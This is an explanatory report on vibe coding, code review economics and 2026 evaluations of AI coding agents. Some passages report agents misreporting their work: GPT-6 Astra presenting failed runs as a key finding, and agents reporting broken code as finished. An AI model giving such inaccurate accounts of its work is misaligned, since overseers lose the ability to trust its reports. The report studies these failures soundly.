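# AI coding agents now and later: how the debate over vibe coding separates present ability from future autonomy

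## What is vibe coding, and what is code review for?

Vibe coding is building software by telling an AI system what you want and accepting the code it produces without reading it. Programmers have argued about it since it got a name in early 2025. Many call it irresponsible for any program that other people depend on, but expect it to become normal as AI models improve. Others hold that no improvement will make it acceptable. Vibe coding calls into question the older habit of code review. On most professional teams, a colleague reads each change to a program before it is added.

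Andrej Karpathy, a founding engineer of OpenAI and former head of AI at Tesla, coined the term "vibe coding" in a post on X in February 2025 to describe programming in which you "forget that the code even exists". The software writer Martin Fowler reprints the post in full in *Vibe Coding* (2026). Karpathy was using Composer, the AI feature of a code editor called Cursor, with Sonnet, one of Anthropic's language models. He dictated his requests aloud, even asking for less padding on a sidebar because he was too lazy to find the setting. He accepted every change and stopped reading the diffs, the line-by-line listings of what a change adds and removes. When an error message appeared, he pasted it back in without comment, which usually fixed the problem. When it didn't, he worked around the bug or asked for random changes until it went away. The code grew until he could no longer follow it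 without a long read.

He claimed only that the method was "not too bad for throwaway weekend projects". In a February 2026 post, which TeamDay's *From Vibe Coding to Agentic Engineering* reproduces, he connected this limit to the models of the time. He recalled that language models in early 2025 were weak enough that people mostly vibe coded for fun, as demos and explorations.

### How the word widened

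People soon used the term more broadly than Karpathy had defined it. Within seven weeks, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) complained in *Not all AI-assisted programming is vibe coding (but vibe coding rocks)* that people applied it to all programming with AI help. Collins Dictionary made it Word of the Year in November 2025. The Collins definition, as Euronews (2025) reported it, covers any use of AI "prompted by a natural language to assist with the writing of computer code". It doesn't mention whether anyone reads the code, so it covers both Karpathy and a professional who checks every line. By February 2026, the engineer Addy Osmani (2026) was calling vibe coding a "suitcase term" in *Agentic Engineering*, because people used it for both weekend hacks and disciplined professional work.

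In that broad sense, vibe coding includes both code that somebody has checked carefully and code that nobody has opened, so the question of whether it is responsible has no answer. The narrow sense is more useful, and this report uses it from here on. Fowler defines vibe coding as building an application by prompting a large language model (LLM) without looking at any of the code. *Vibe coding*, a glossary entry from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, likewise excludes AI-generated code that a human reviews. Willison argued in *Will the future of software development run on vibes?* (2025) that even if an LLM wrote every line, it was only a "typing assistant" if a person then reviewed, tested and understood the code. His rule in March 2025 for code that real users would depend on was to commit nothing he could not explain to somebody else, though his practice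 had shifted by 2026.

None of these writers opposed vibe coding altogether. Willison had published more than 80 vibe-coded experiments by then, and he thought the practice reasonable when the stakes are low, the program handles no passwords or private data that could leak, and it can't run up a bill on a paid service. In May 2026, Fowler took a similar position, reserving vibe coding for disposable software used only by its author and a few collaborators who accept the risk.

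In February 2026, Karpathy proposed "agentic engineering" as a separate name for what professionals do when they let AI write their code but remain responsible for it. Kolkov quotes his reasons in *From Vibe Coding to Agentic Engineering*. Karpathy chose "agentic" because programmers now direct agents and write almost nothing by hand, and "engineering" because directing them well takes expertise. In Osmani's account, the person writes a plan, gives the agent one well-defined task at a time, and reviews each diff as strictly as a colleague's. The AI writes the code, and the person is responsible for the architecture and the correctness of the result. Fowler calls the same practice agentic programming.

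### How a coding agent works, and how its code gets merged

An LLM is a program trained to continue a piece of text, and text is all it can return. A coding agent wraps the model in a second program, the harness, that turns some of that text into action. Willison, in *How coding agents work*, describes the mechanism, which runs roughly like this when a user asks for a fix to a crashing login page:

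1. The harness sends the model the user's request, together with a system prompt (standing instructions from the agent's maker, sometimes hundreds of lines long) and a list of tools the model may call.
2. The model replies with a request for a tool, for example to open the file that handles logins.
3. The harness runs the tool and adds the result to the text.
4. The harness sends the whole text back, because the model keeps no memory from one call to the next. The model's next reply may ask for an edit, the one after that for a test run.
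5. The cycle repeats until the model replies with a final message and no further tool request.

Willison thinks a few dozen lines of code are enough for a simple coding agent, though a good one takes far more work. The most important tool is the one that runs code, because it lets the agent run a program, see it fail and try again. Willison writes in *What is agentic engineering?* that an LLM's output is of limited value without this tool. In his post, Karpathy described passing error messages back to the model himself. Agents like Claude Code, which Anthropic released three weeks after the post, do this automatically. Their results still depend on the quality of the feedback, and Osmani warns that without tests an agent will report broken code as finished.

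On a professional team, the agent or the developer running it submits finished work as a pull request, which GitHub's *About pull requests* defines as a proposal to merge changes from one branch of the code (a separate line of work) into another. Colleagues see the diff and can comment on particular lines. Microsoft's *What are pull requests?* says that projects commonly require at least one other collaborator to approve the change and the automated checks to pass before a merge. These checks usually build the software and run its tests on every change. The merge button stays disabled until both conditions are met. A project can also have GitHub cancel an approval when new changes arrive, a setting described in GitHub's *About protected branches*, so that code added after a review needs a new approval. Merging makes the change part of the main version, from which the team builds what its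 users receive.

### What human review is for, and how well it works

In *The End of Code Review*, the computer scientist Martin Monperrus summarizes the research on code review as four overlapping goals: finding defects before users meet them, enforcing style and conventions, passing knowledge between colleagues, and keeping a team aware of how its code is changing. He argues that AI agents now meet all four better than people do. Finding defects concerns whether the program works today, while the other three goals concern whether people will be able to change it later.

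The strongest early evidence for review comes from a much more formal procedure than the pull request. *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (Fagan, 1976) described inspections at IBM. About four people, each with a set role, met for no more than two hours at a time while one of them talked through the program's logic, covering every branch at least once. They looked for errors and left the fixing for later. Fagan reported a trial at the insurer Aetna, where two programmers wrote a program of 4,439 statements. Design and code inspections together caught 82% of the errors found, and the programmers' later testing caught the rest. The acceptance test and six months of use revealed no others. The job took 46.5 programmer-days against an estimate of 62. In a separate study at IBM, inspected code had 38% fewer errors per thousand lines than code that went through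 a less formal "walk-through".

Those figures are impressive, but they come from a small base. The Aetna result covers one program, and its 82% cannot include errors that nobody noticed. Inspection was also slow. Fagan put the whole process at 90 to 100 person-hours for systems software. Over the following decades, most teams moved to a lighter process in which one or two colleagues read a small change on their own schedule and type comments into a tool.

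This lighter kind of review turned out to do something different from what its users thought. For *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (2013), Bacchelli and Bird surveyed 873 programmers at Microsoft, observed 17 developers and sorted 570 review comments by subject. Finding defects was the most popular reason for reviewing, and 44% of those surveyed put it first. But only 14% of the comments were about defects, mostly small logic errors such as a missed corner case. Five comments concerned security. The largest group, 29%, suggested tidier or more readable code.

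Bacchelli and Bird attribute the gap to how well reviewers understand the change. A reviewer who doesn't know why a change was made, or what the surrounding code does, can correct the formatting but will rarely find a deep fault. In the survey, 91% said that unfamiliar files took them longer to review. Reviewers often went to the author's desk to ask about the code. Asking seems less likely to help when an agent wrote the code and the person who prompted it hasn't read it.

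Two years later, three Microsoft engineers drew a harsher conclusion from similar numbers in *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs* (Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford, 2015). They reported that about 15% of review comments pointed to a possible defect, while at least half were about maintainability. Developers found only a third of the comments on their code useful when the reviewer was new to that part of the code, and about two thirds by the reviewer's third visit. Comments were also less useful on changes that touched 20 or more files. Each developer spent six hours a week on review, and the median wait for all the approvals a change needed was about 24 hours.

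Their title overstates their findings. *Code Reviews Do Find Bugs*, a post on the software blog Entropic Thoughts, points out that the share of comments that mention defects differs from the share of defects that reviewers catch. If each review draws four comments and 15% of comments mention defects, there are 0.6 defect comments per review, so roughly half of all reviews could flag a possible bug, which would be a good result. Measuring the share of defects caught would require counting the bugs that reviewers missed, which neither Microsoft study did. The post also cites a more direct measure from a 2010 book on software research: during the first hour of reviewing in a day, a reader finds roughly one defect every ten minutes, provided they cover no more than about 50 lines in that time.

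Human review catches faults best when the change is small, the reviewer already knows the code, and the pace is a few hundred lines an hour. Willison estimated in March 2025 that LLMs produced code ten times faster than the most skilled programmers. Reviewers can keep up with that output only by reading faster, which makes them miss more faults.

### Four degrees of autonomy

Teams can give AI more or less of this process, and arguments about vibe coding go more smoothly when people specify how much the AI does. Four arrangements cover most cases.

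| Degree | Who writes the code | What checks it before use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person, with suggestions from an AI | The person, while editing |
| 2 | An agent | A person who reads the change, usually with automated tests as well |
| 3 | An agent | Other software: tests, security scanners or AI reviewers |
| 4 | An agent | Nothing; faults come to light in use |

Agentic engineering as Osmani describes it is the second degree, and Karpathy's weekend projects were the fourth. People tend to overlook the third. The engineer Dan Luu gives an example in *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, where he describes a workflow he has seen that uses heavy testing and no human review. He rates its results well above those of any team he knows of that relies on review. This is one engineer's experience, but the workflow is a serious attempt to make reliable software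 without anyone reading the code.

Both the third and the fourth degree produce unreviewed code, meaning code that no person has read before use, and both count as vibe coding in the narrow sense. Debaters often confuse code that no human has read with code that nothing has checked. A weekend app that leaks its users' data is evidence about the fourth degree, but it is little evidence about a team that runs thousands of tests on every change. Nor does that team's good record justify prompting, glancing at the screen and publishing. In GitHub's settings, approval by a reviewer and the passing of automated checks are separate requirements, and a project can require either without the other.

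The label can also mislead in the other direction, because a person can click "approve" without reading the change. Monperrus argues that reviews of agent-written code tend to become rubber stamps, because the code looks right, the tests pass and real scrutiny takes too much effort. When that happens, a change enters the main version with a colleague's approval even though nobody has read the code.

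## Why can someone reject unreviewed code today and expect to accept it later?

In *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I'd like*, Willison (2026) repeated his view that vibe coding software for other people is "grossly irresponsible", but admitted that he had stopped reading every line of his own production code because the agents had become more reliable. Programmers who discussed the post in a Hacker News thread of the same title that May were similarly torn. One of them, linuxhansl, works on database optimizers and would never ship a critical project without understanding every line, except perhaps in the tests, but ends the comment with "Maybe in a year or two that will be different." Another, keeda, still reviews nearly every line but thinks all coding will become vibe coding. *Surfing the Vibe Continuum*, a 2026 essay by a teacher who had spent months building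 software with agents, also allows for change, saying that design choices with no clear right answer "remain, for now, judgment calls".

People usually refuse to merge unread code because of how often agents make mistakes and how much harm those mistakes do. If those facts change, the same reasoning leads to a different conclusion, so someone can consistently reject unread code today and expect to accept it later.

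### When reading a change pays

Suppose an agent has finished a change and the tests pass. Reading the change before merging it pays when

p × d × L > R

Here p is the chance that the change still contains a serious fault after the tests, and d is the chance that a reader catches the fault if it is there. L is the loss if the fault reaches users, and R is the effort of reading the code. *Surfing the Vibe Continuum* has an example of a fault that a reader can catch and a test may miss. In it, a statistical program should include "fixed effects", which allow for lasting differences between groups. A reader can see at a glance whether the code includes them, but the table of results can look plausible either way.

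The numbers in the table and all the worked examples below are illustrative. The assumptions are that reading costs $75 and that a reader catches half of the serious faults.

| Chance of a serious fault (p) | Loss if it reaches users (L) | Expected saving from reading | Does reading pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $20,000 | $200 | Yes |
| 0.2% | $20,000 | $20 | No |
| 0.2% | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | Yes |
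| 2% | $50 | $0.50 | No |

The first two rows differ only in the agent, so a person who insists on reading the code in the first case and skips it in the second has kept the same standards. The break-even point for a $20,000 loss is p = 0.75%. In the third row, a fault could cost a million dollars, so reading is worthwhile even with the better agent. The fourth row is a weekend project, where reading isn't worthwhile with either agent.

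Much of the disagreement over code review is about which numbers to use in the calculation. Monperrus reasons in the same way and concludes that human review already costs more than it returns on routine changes. He would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new architecture and regulated code. That exception could well cover linuxhansl's database optimizer, so the two may not disagree about any particular change. Willison stopped reading one kind of code, simple web endpoints that run a database query and return the result, because he was confident that Claude Code gets them right. In the Hacker News thread, jwpapi disputed the value of p, replying that even such an endpoint involves decisions about error handling, naming and query efficiency. Another commenter, underdeserver, addressed R by asking why anyone would skip a review that takes two minutes. At $100 an hour, two minutes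 cost about $3, so the $20 saving in the second row would justify reading the code.

A reader can also choose how long to look, although the rule treats reading as all or nothing. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) works out how long to check AI work when each extra minute is slightly less likely to turn up a fault than the one before. In its example, a fault takes five minutes to find on average and ten minutes to repair on the spot, while a missed fault takes up 600 minutes later. Checking is then worthwhile only if the error rate is above 5 / (600 − 10), or about 0.85%. Above that rate, the best checking time grows with the logarithm of the error rate, so each tenfold drop in the error rate shortens it by about 11.5 minutes.

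As long as checking is worthwhile, a worker who knows the AI's true error rate lets faults through at the same rate, 0.85%, however good the AI is. A better AI speeds up the work but doesn't reduce faults in the finished product until its error rate drops below the threshold and checking stops. This result depends on Lijo's assumption about how people find faults, but it suggests that a team could get much better agents and see no fall in bug reports, because its members had sensibly responded by reading less of the code.

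Lijo also shows that underestimating the AI's error rate wastes more time than overestimating it. A worker who underestimates it tenfold saves about 12 minutes of working time per task but loses about 33 minutes overall once the later effects of the faults are counted. A worker who overestimates it tenfold loses only about 7 minutes. Someone unsure how good current agents are therefore has a reason to keep reading the code for a while after it might have become unnecessary.

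Better automated review can change the answer as much as better automated coding can. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) gave AI reviewers 1,000 changes from open-source projects, each with a bug that people had found and fixed. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 caught 47.7% of the bugs in its top five comments. Five months later, in July 2026, the best reviewer was Opus 5, which caught 71.9%. Suppose a team with p = 2% and L = $20,000 runs such a reviewer before deciding whether a person should read the change, and that people catch half of the faults the AI misses. With the older model, about 1.05% of changes would still contain a serious fault, and human reading would save $105 per change. With the newer one, about 0.56% would, and the saving would be $56, which is less than the $75 that reading costs. So a team could have been right to require human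 reading in February and to drop it in July. This assumes that the catch rates carry over to the team's own faults, but Yang and colleagues found that AI reviewers did worse on large changes and much worse on a company's private code.

The size of a change affects human readers too. A change twice as long has roughly twice the chance of a fault and takes twice as long to read, so p and R rise together and the answer stays the same unless d falls. It often does, because reviewers lose track of changes that touch many files.

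d may also fall over the years if people lose the skill of reading code. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, sorted the claims in a sample of 3,100 blog posts and Reddit threads into a causal theory. Many practitioners in their sample hold that people learn to review by writing code and by having others review it carefully, so a team that does less of both will review worse. They also say that a heavy load makes people skim. These are opinions, which Agarwal and colleagues offer as hypotheses for others to test. If they are right, a team could stop reading for a bad reason. When d falls from 50% to 15%, reading a change from the first row of the table saves only $60 and no longer pays, though the agent is as unreliable as before.

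In that case the unread change still carries an expected loss of $400. A team can use the rule to decide whether reading is worth the money, but not whether the change is fit to ship. In the Hacker News thread, zarzavat wrote that AI systems had not become more trustworthy and that their errors were only more subtle. If so, d is falling, and more human reading is a poor remedy. Better tests, smaller changes, or keeping agents away from that part of the program would help more.

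The rule also applies to each change separately, but losses add up. In the same thread, wg0 compared agents to a car driven a thousand times faster on a road with a tenth of the bumps. If a team goes from merging 100 changes a month at p = 2% to 2,000 a month at p = 0.2%, serious faults rise from two a month to four, even though each change is ten times safer. Reading all 2,000 changes would cost $150,000 and save $40,000, so skipping review would still make sense, but the team would be wrong to tell its users that the product had become more reliable.

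Finally, the rule accounts only for faults. People also learn how their program works by reading its code, and a team that stops reading builds up comprehension debt, a growing gap between the code it owns and the code its members understand. If that knowledge is worth more than $55 per change to a team, the team should keep reading the code in the second row's case too.

### Observed, forecast and normative claims

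Arguments about unreviewed code mix observations of how a particular model performs now, forecasts of how a later one will perform, and normative claims about who must answer for the result. One comment in the Hacker News thread, by kelnos, contains all three. The commenter still reviews all the code the LLM generates, but finds it more tempting to stop as time passes without obvious errors. Agents may someday be so good that professional standards allow vibe coding, kelnos adds, and whoever uses them will still be responsible when something breaks. Each claim could be true or false regardless of the others, and different evidence bears on each.

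Counting can refute an observed claim. A team that says reading code no longer pays can keep reading for a while and record the share of changes in which a reader finds a serious fault that the tests missed. This share is p × d, so the team doesn't need to estimate p and d separately. With R = $75 and L = $20,000, reading costs more than it saves when the share falls below 0.375%, or about one change in 267.

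Showing that the share is so low takes many checks. Lijo applies a standard statistical result, which says that you need about 3/t clean checks in a row to be 95% confident that a rate is below a threshold t. That means 352 clean drafts in Lijo's own example and about 800 clean changes in the example here. Ten faults in those 800 would refute the team's claim. The count holds only for the model and the kind of work that the team sampled. If a new model comes out every few months, a small team may not finish checking before its agents change.

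People can skip review on easier work. In 2026, Lijo had Claude Haiku 5.5 write 140 short financial briefs and found no errors, which puts its error rate on such briefs below about 2.1% with 95% confidence. At the costs Lijo had set, checking was worthwhile only if the error rate was above 4.5%, so skipping it was justified for those briefs. About 67 error-free briefs would have been enough to show this.

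A forecast about future agents is harder to refute than a claim about current ones, because the models it concerns don't exist yet. It needs to name a task and a date so that people can later check whether it came true. Until then, evidence such as growth in the length of tasks that agents complete can only make it more or less likely. *Surfing the Vibe Continuum* makes a checkable forecast that nobody will be writing code by hand within a year. The author still expects people to review code, and thinks that reading it is often the quickest way to find out what an agent did.

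Better models won't settle a disagreement about accountability, because no fault rate can refute a normative claim. In the Hacker News thread, one commenter argued that an AI cannot be held accountable for its mistakes and so should not do your job for you. An agent that never made a mistake would not disprove that premise. Evidence does bear on whether a person who must answer for code must also read it. Willison recalls managing engineers who relied on another team's image-resizing service. He read its documentation and would have opened its code only if something went wrong. People evidently answer for products that contain code they haven't read. But Willison also sees a difference, because the other team had a professional reputation to protect and Claude Code has none.

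People can use the word "irresponsible" to make any of these claims. If they mean that current agents make too many mistakes, they should name the agent and expect to change their mind when it improves. They have no reason to add "for now" if they mean that a person must always understand what they ship.

### Mixing up the dates

People who favour unreviewed code sometimes use a forecast to excuse what they do today. *You're Not Taking On Enough Tech Debt*, a post on the blog SingulariTea, concedes that most vibe coders overestimate what current models can do, but says they will be more right than wrong over time if the models keep improving. That may be so, but current models write the code they ship now. In the worked example, a team that assumes p is already 0.2% when it is really 2% saves $75 by not reading a change but gives up $200, so it loses $125 on every change until the forecast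 comes true.

Lijo tested how a mistaken belief of this sort affects an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which checked financial briefs against company filings. Of 40 drafts, 30% contained a wrong figure that Lijo had planted. When Lijo gave the reviewer the true error rate, it looked something up for every draft and let no wrong figure through. When Lijo said the rate was 3%, it looked nothing up for 29 of the 40, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. Telling it to treat the 3% as unverified barely helped. Every miss came from a review that had never looked at the relevant line, so the reviewer missed errors it was able to catch because it didn't check for them.

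This was one AI reviewer following costs written into its instructions, and people may behave differently. But they can make the same mistake for a different reason. Willison worries about what he calls the normalization of deviance, in which each time an agent gets something right unwatched, he becomes a little more likely to trust it later at the wrong moment. A run of 50 good changes feels like proof, but an agent that gets each change wrong with probability p = 2% would still produce such a run more than a third of the time.

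Opponents of unreviewed code make the reverse error when they treat today's failures as permanent. In the Hacker News thread, overgard described using Claude on a licensing system for a product. When asked for a configurable limit on the free trial, Claude let users change the limit themselves in the settings. It also set up a login page that created an account for anyone who typed in an email address. These are serious faults, and good evidence about security-related code in May 2026. But overgard concludes, without limiting the claim to current systems, that such systems do not think and that nobody can outsource their thinking to them. Two mistakes by one model can't support a claim about all later models. The gain that Yang and colleagues measured in five months shows how quickly this kind of evidence goes out of date.

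A third mistake is to promise, without giving a date, that the next model will fix things. The commenter andy_ppp predicted in the thread that within two years AI would program better than 99% of programmers. The prediction doesn't specify how to measure programming skill, but it has a deadline, so people can check it in May 2028. In the same comment, andy_ppp then invites readers to imagine where things will be "in 5 or 10 years", which nothing could count against. If one model disappoints, people can make the same promise about the next, and anyone who relies on it can go on merging unread code indefinitely. Without a date, the promise is also useless for making decisions, because the downside of waiting for a better model depends on how long the wait is.

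### Will later models repair today's code?

A better argument for relying on future models is that the faults today's agents leave in unread code matter little because later models will find and fix them. This argument doesn't confuse present ability with future ability, since it relies on future models only for work done in the future.

People usually explain this in terms of technical debt, the shortcuts in a program that make it harder to change later. Shapiro, in *This is a Time of Technical Deflation*, argues that the cost of cleaning up code keeps falling, which makes technical debt "a wise investment". Duffield (2026), in *Negative-interest tech debt*, writes that if AI improves enough, a bad design decision may be easier to reverse in six months than it is now, even if a lot of new code depends on it by then. The SingulariTea post compares this with the 1990s, when programmers could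 neglect speed because faster processors were on the way.

In *Stop worrying about technical debt*, written in July 2026, the founder Charlie Graham says that such debt now "just lasts until the next model comes out". Whenever a new frontier model appears, he has it go through his company's code and fix the security, performance and quality problems that older models missed.

Whether it makes sense to wait for a cheaper AI check depends on how much a fault would cost in the meantime. Suppose a change has a 1% chance of containing a fault that a reader would catch, and such a fault has a 5% chance each month of surfacing and costing $20,000. The chance that it surfaces within a year is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%, so the expected loss over the year is about $92. Waiting a year for an AI check that costs $1, instead of paying a person $75 to read the change now, saves $74, which is about $18 less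 than the expected loss. If the fault would cost only $2,000, the expected loss is about $9, and waiting saves about $65 overall.

In the $2,000 case, however, the later repair hardly matters to the decision, because reading the change would have cost $75 and saved $20 at most. The argument changes the decision only when the loss is between $7,500 and about $16,100. In that range, reading would be worth the $75 if no better check were coming, but waiting a year for the check is cheaper.

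The length of the wait matters as much as the size of the loss. Reading the code now costs $75. With $20,000 at stake, waiting is cheaper if the $1 check arrives within about nine months, but if it takes two years, the expected loss grows to about $142. The forecast also has to be likely enough. With $10,000 at stake, waiting costs about $47 in total if the check arrives after a year and about $100 if it never comes. Waiting is therefore cheaper on average only for someone who gives the forecast at least a 47% chance.

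Those who argue for waiting have a good reply: some of the checking can be done now. An AI reviewer can look at the change today for another dollar. If it catches half the faults a human reader would, the expected loss over the year falls to $46, and waiting costs less even with $20,000 at stake. Graham does roughly this. He has AI review code before it goes in, and he advises against letting AI "spray bad code" over a product with no review. His practice supports replacing human readers with software, but it gives little support to shipping unchecked code.

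To see how much repair happens, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, examined about 302,600 commits (saved changes) by AI assistants in public projects. They ran automated code checkers before and after each commit to find the problems it had introduced, then looked for the same problems in the latest version of the project. They found that 22.7% of the problems were still there. In one project, GitHub Copilot had written a line that could let an attacker run commands on the machine, and a later commit made with Copilot's help removed it.

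Most of the problems went away, which gives the repair argument some support. But some may have disappeared only because somebody deleted or rewrote the surrounding code for another reason. And 89.3% of the problems were "code smells", signs of untidy code that rarely hurt a user. The study, which ran to March 2026, is therefore better evidence that untidiness is temporary than that dangerous faults are.

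When a fault is dangerous, repair can come too late. A later model can close the hole through which a program leaked its users' medical records, but it can't get the records back. Nor can it undo an injury or an unrecoverable payment to the wrong account. Attackers will have the later models too, so the monthly chance that a fault surfaces may rise while the team waits. At 10% a month, the expected loss over the year in the first example rises from $92 to about $144. The comparison with faster processors doesn't hold for dangerous faults, because a slow program in the 1990s did its users no lasting harm while they waited for a new computer.

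Repair also gets harder when other code depends on the fault. *Surfing the Vibe Continuum* describes a vibe-coded feature that let a teaching platform's chatbots search class transcripts. It worked well in the author's own tests, but the platform's developer said it would have to be started again because it was in a part of the system that was never meant for it. Anything built on top would have been slower and less reliable. The developer caught this early; after a year of further features, a repair would also have had to change all of them. Graham makes an exception for architecture for this reason, "at least as of July 2026".

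One Happy Fellow, in *The Subprime Technical Debt Crisis*, thinks the problem is general, because the work of fixing technical debt grows faster than the debt itself, and teams with better models will use them to write more code, up to the limit of what the models can handle. On this view, when progress levels off, those teams will own programs that neither people nor any available model can understand. Krouse, in *Vibe code is legacy code*, compared asking AI to fix code you don't understand to "paying off credit card debt with another credit card". Duffield's argument amounts to saying that later models will make the code easier to fix. That is true only while models improve faster than the mess grows, and Duffield himself calls it a gamble.

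In *Tech debt is weird*, Duke (2026) replies to Duffield that technical debt costs money long before anyone repays it. If nobody knows how part of a system works, an outage there can take twice as long to fix. The models that do the repairs cost money too, and in his experience they add to the debt unless somebody guides them closely. He has also grown suspicious of predictions that let him do the work he finds easy and fun.

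The worked example leaves out another risk because it treats each change as a separate small bet, while a company that postpones checking bets all of its code on the same better model. If that model comes late, every fault it was meant to fix is still there. On 10,000 changes with $10,000 at stake in each, waiting would save the company about $280,000 if the model arrives on time and cost it an extra $250,000 if it never does. A company that could not survive that loss should read more of its code now than the averages alone would justify.

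## How good is agents' code today when nobody reads it?

Whether a team should read its agents' code depends largely on p, the chance that a change still contains a serious fault after passing the tests. Published benchmarks for coding agents usually measure the share of difficult tasks that an agent completes, which is only indirect evidence about p. A score of 80% doesn't mean that one change in five is faulty, because the benchmark tasks are usually harder than a team's ordinary work and many of the failures are obvious to anyone who runs the program.

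### Late-2026 models on real work

In November 2026, the research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks that its own staff do. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that no model met the standard for employees on any task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 about 82%, although the two are about equal on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. However, two Claude models matched a contractor at analyzing a data center.

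Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that, in an October round, Epoch gave six models 11 tasks in five areas, including interactive data tools, graphic design and research planning. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much background as a new hire would get, and one attempt without human help. Graders used a rubric listing the points on which they would judge an employee's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains that a score of 100% means Epoch could safely automate the task. The leaders in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65%, and Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work. If the two rounds are comparable, Anthropic's model gained about 17 points within a month and OpenAI's gained none.

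On research tasks in November, the models repeatedly reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which suggests that agents may not catch their own mistakes.

In October, GPT-6 Astra was running a small experiment on other language models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Because the experiment ran and produced a result that looked interesting, somebody had to look at the settings or the empty answers to see that it was wrong.

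In *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), Epoch AI researcher Anson Ho describes the same problem in a purely software task. In February he asked Claude Code to rebuild the web page for an economic model with more than forty parameters. It quickly produced a working, attractive site, but many of the site's predictions were far from those of the official version, including much lower growth in world output. Ho judged it unusable. He could tell because he had the official version to compare it with, which someone building such a model for the first time would not have.

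Epoch's headline result still makes agents' coding look worse than it is. Most of the 11 tasks were not mainly programming, and the strongest models did best on well-defined work such as coding and data analysis. Epoch also dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. If Epoch keeps removing tasks that models have mastered, the remaining ones will always be those that models fail.

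The same models score very differently on other recent tests, as the table below shows. In *Fable 5.2 vs Fable 5.1*, Sobel (2026) tested both models for Snorkel AI, which sells training data to AI developers, on 26 difficult coding tasks. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) used 206 tasks from 11 fields, including software engineering, law and chip design. The Remote Labor Index consists of freelance projects, some of them web apps, and human judges compare the AI's work on each project with a paid professional's. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives the share of projects on which judges rated the AI's work at least as good as the professional's.

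| Test | What counts as success | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch's own work, November 2026 | Share of the employee standard met | Fable 5.2: about 82%; GPT-6.2 Astra: 65% |
| Snorkel's coding tasks, November 2026 | Task solved on the first attempt | Fable 5.2: 71%; Fable 5.1: 53% |
| GDPx, November 2026 | Task solved, in most fields | GPT-6.2 Astra: 19.3%; Fable 5.2: 16.4% |
| Remote Labor Index, mid-2026 models | Work at least as good as a professional's | Fable 5: 15.8%; Opus 4.8: 8.3%; GPT-5.5: 6.3% |

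Fable 5.2's scores range from 16% to 82%, mostly because testers chose different tasks and definitions of success. A model's overall rank is also a poor guide to how well it codes, since Kan and colleagues rank GPT-6.2 Astra first on GDPx but call it bad at software engineering. Agents' improvement is clearer than their current ability. The best agent on the Remote Labor Index scored 2.5% when the index came out, and Fable 5 scored six times that.

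Even a large gain on such a test may not make unread code safer, because the faults that matter most when nobody reads the code are in work that looks finished. Sobel found that Fable 5.2 solved more tasks as terminal failures in the middle of a run nearly disappeared. That makes the agent more useful, but users already notice when a run breaks down and can restart it.

### Why passing tests is not enough

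SWE-bench Verified, for years the standard test of coding agents, consists of 500 reported problems from 12 open-source Python projects. The agent writes a patch (a code change) to fix each problem, and an automated grader runs tests on it. Someone who merges every patch that passes its tests relies on the same kind of evidence.

METR, a research organization that measures what AI systems can do, examined the limits of that evidence. For METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (March 2026), four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches. Maintainers are the people who decide what a project merges. The patches came from GPT-5 and four Claude models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written a patch. They accepted each patch or requested changes, and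 gave their main reason.

Maintainers don't always agree, so METR also showed them 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of those. METR divided every model's merge rate by 68%, so a model with a merge rate of 34% would score 50%. This adjustment narrowed the gap between test pass rates and merge rates from 35 percentage points to 24. METR concluded that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

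The maintainers' objections went beyond minor details. In a second analysis, METR counted a patch as a success if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to something they would merge. About 85% of the human patches met this standard, but the models' scores were still only about half of what the automated grader gave them.

Maintainers rejected some of the passing patches because they did not fix the problem or because they broke other code, and others because the code was wordy or ignored the project's conventions, so we can't conclude that half of the passing patches were broken. When a team merges code without reading it, a bug causes problems as soon as a user runs into it, but untidy code causes problems only later, when somebody has to change the program.

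The mix of reasons changed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed far more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found faults in the core function of more of its passing patches. Claude Opus 4 then turned many outright failures into patches whose only problem was code quality, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved that quality. GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than the Claude models'.

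METR's set-up helped the agents in some ways. METR deleted stray debugging files from the patches and told maintainers to overlook missing tests. The patches were also small, since the human solutions changed about 17 lines on average. But the agents had only one attempt, whereas human contributors usually get comments and try again. METR also thinks better prompting could fix many of the quality problems. The study therefore shows fairly well what happens when somebody prompts an agent once and merges whatever passes, but it shows less about how an agent performs with several rounds of criticism.

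The study also doesn't show whether the gap is growing. Merge rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the difference shrinks to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, if the comparison includes only models that were the best of their time. METR warns that newer models might give different results. Claude Fable 5 scored 95.0% on SWE-bench Verified in June 2026, but applying a ratio from 2025 to that score wouldn't show how many of its patches a maintainer would accept.

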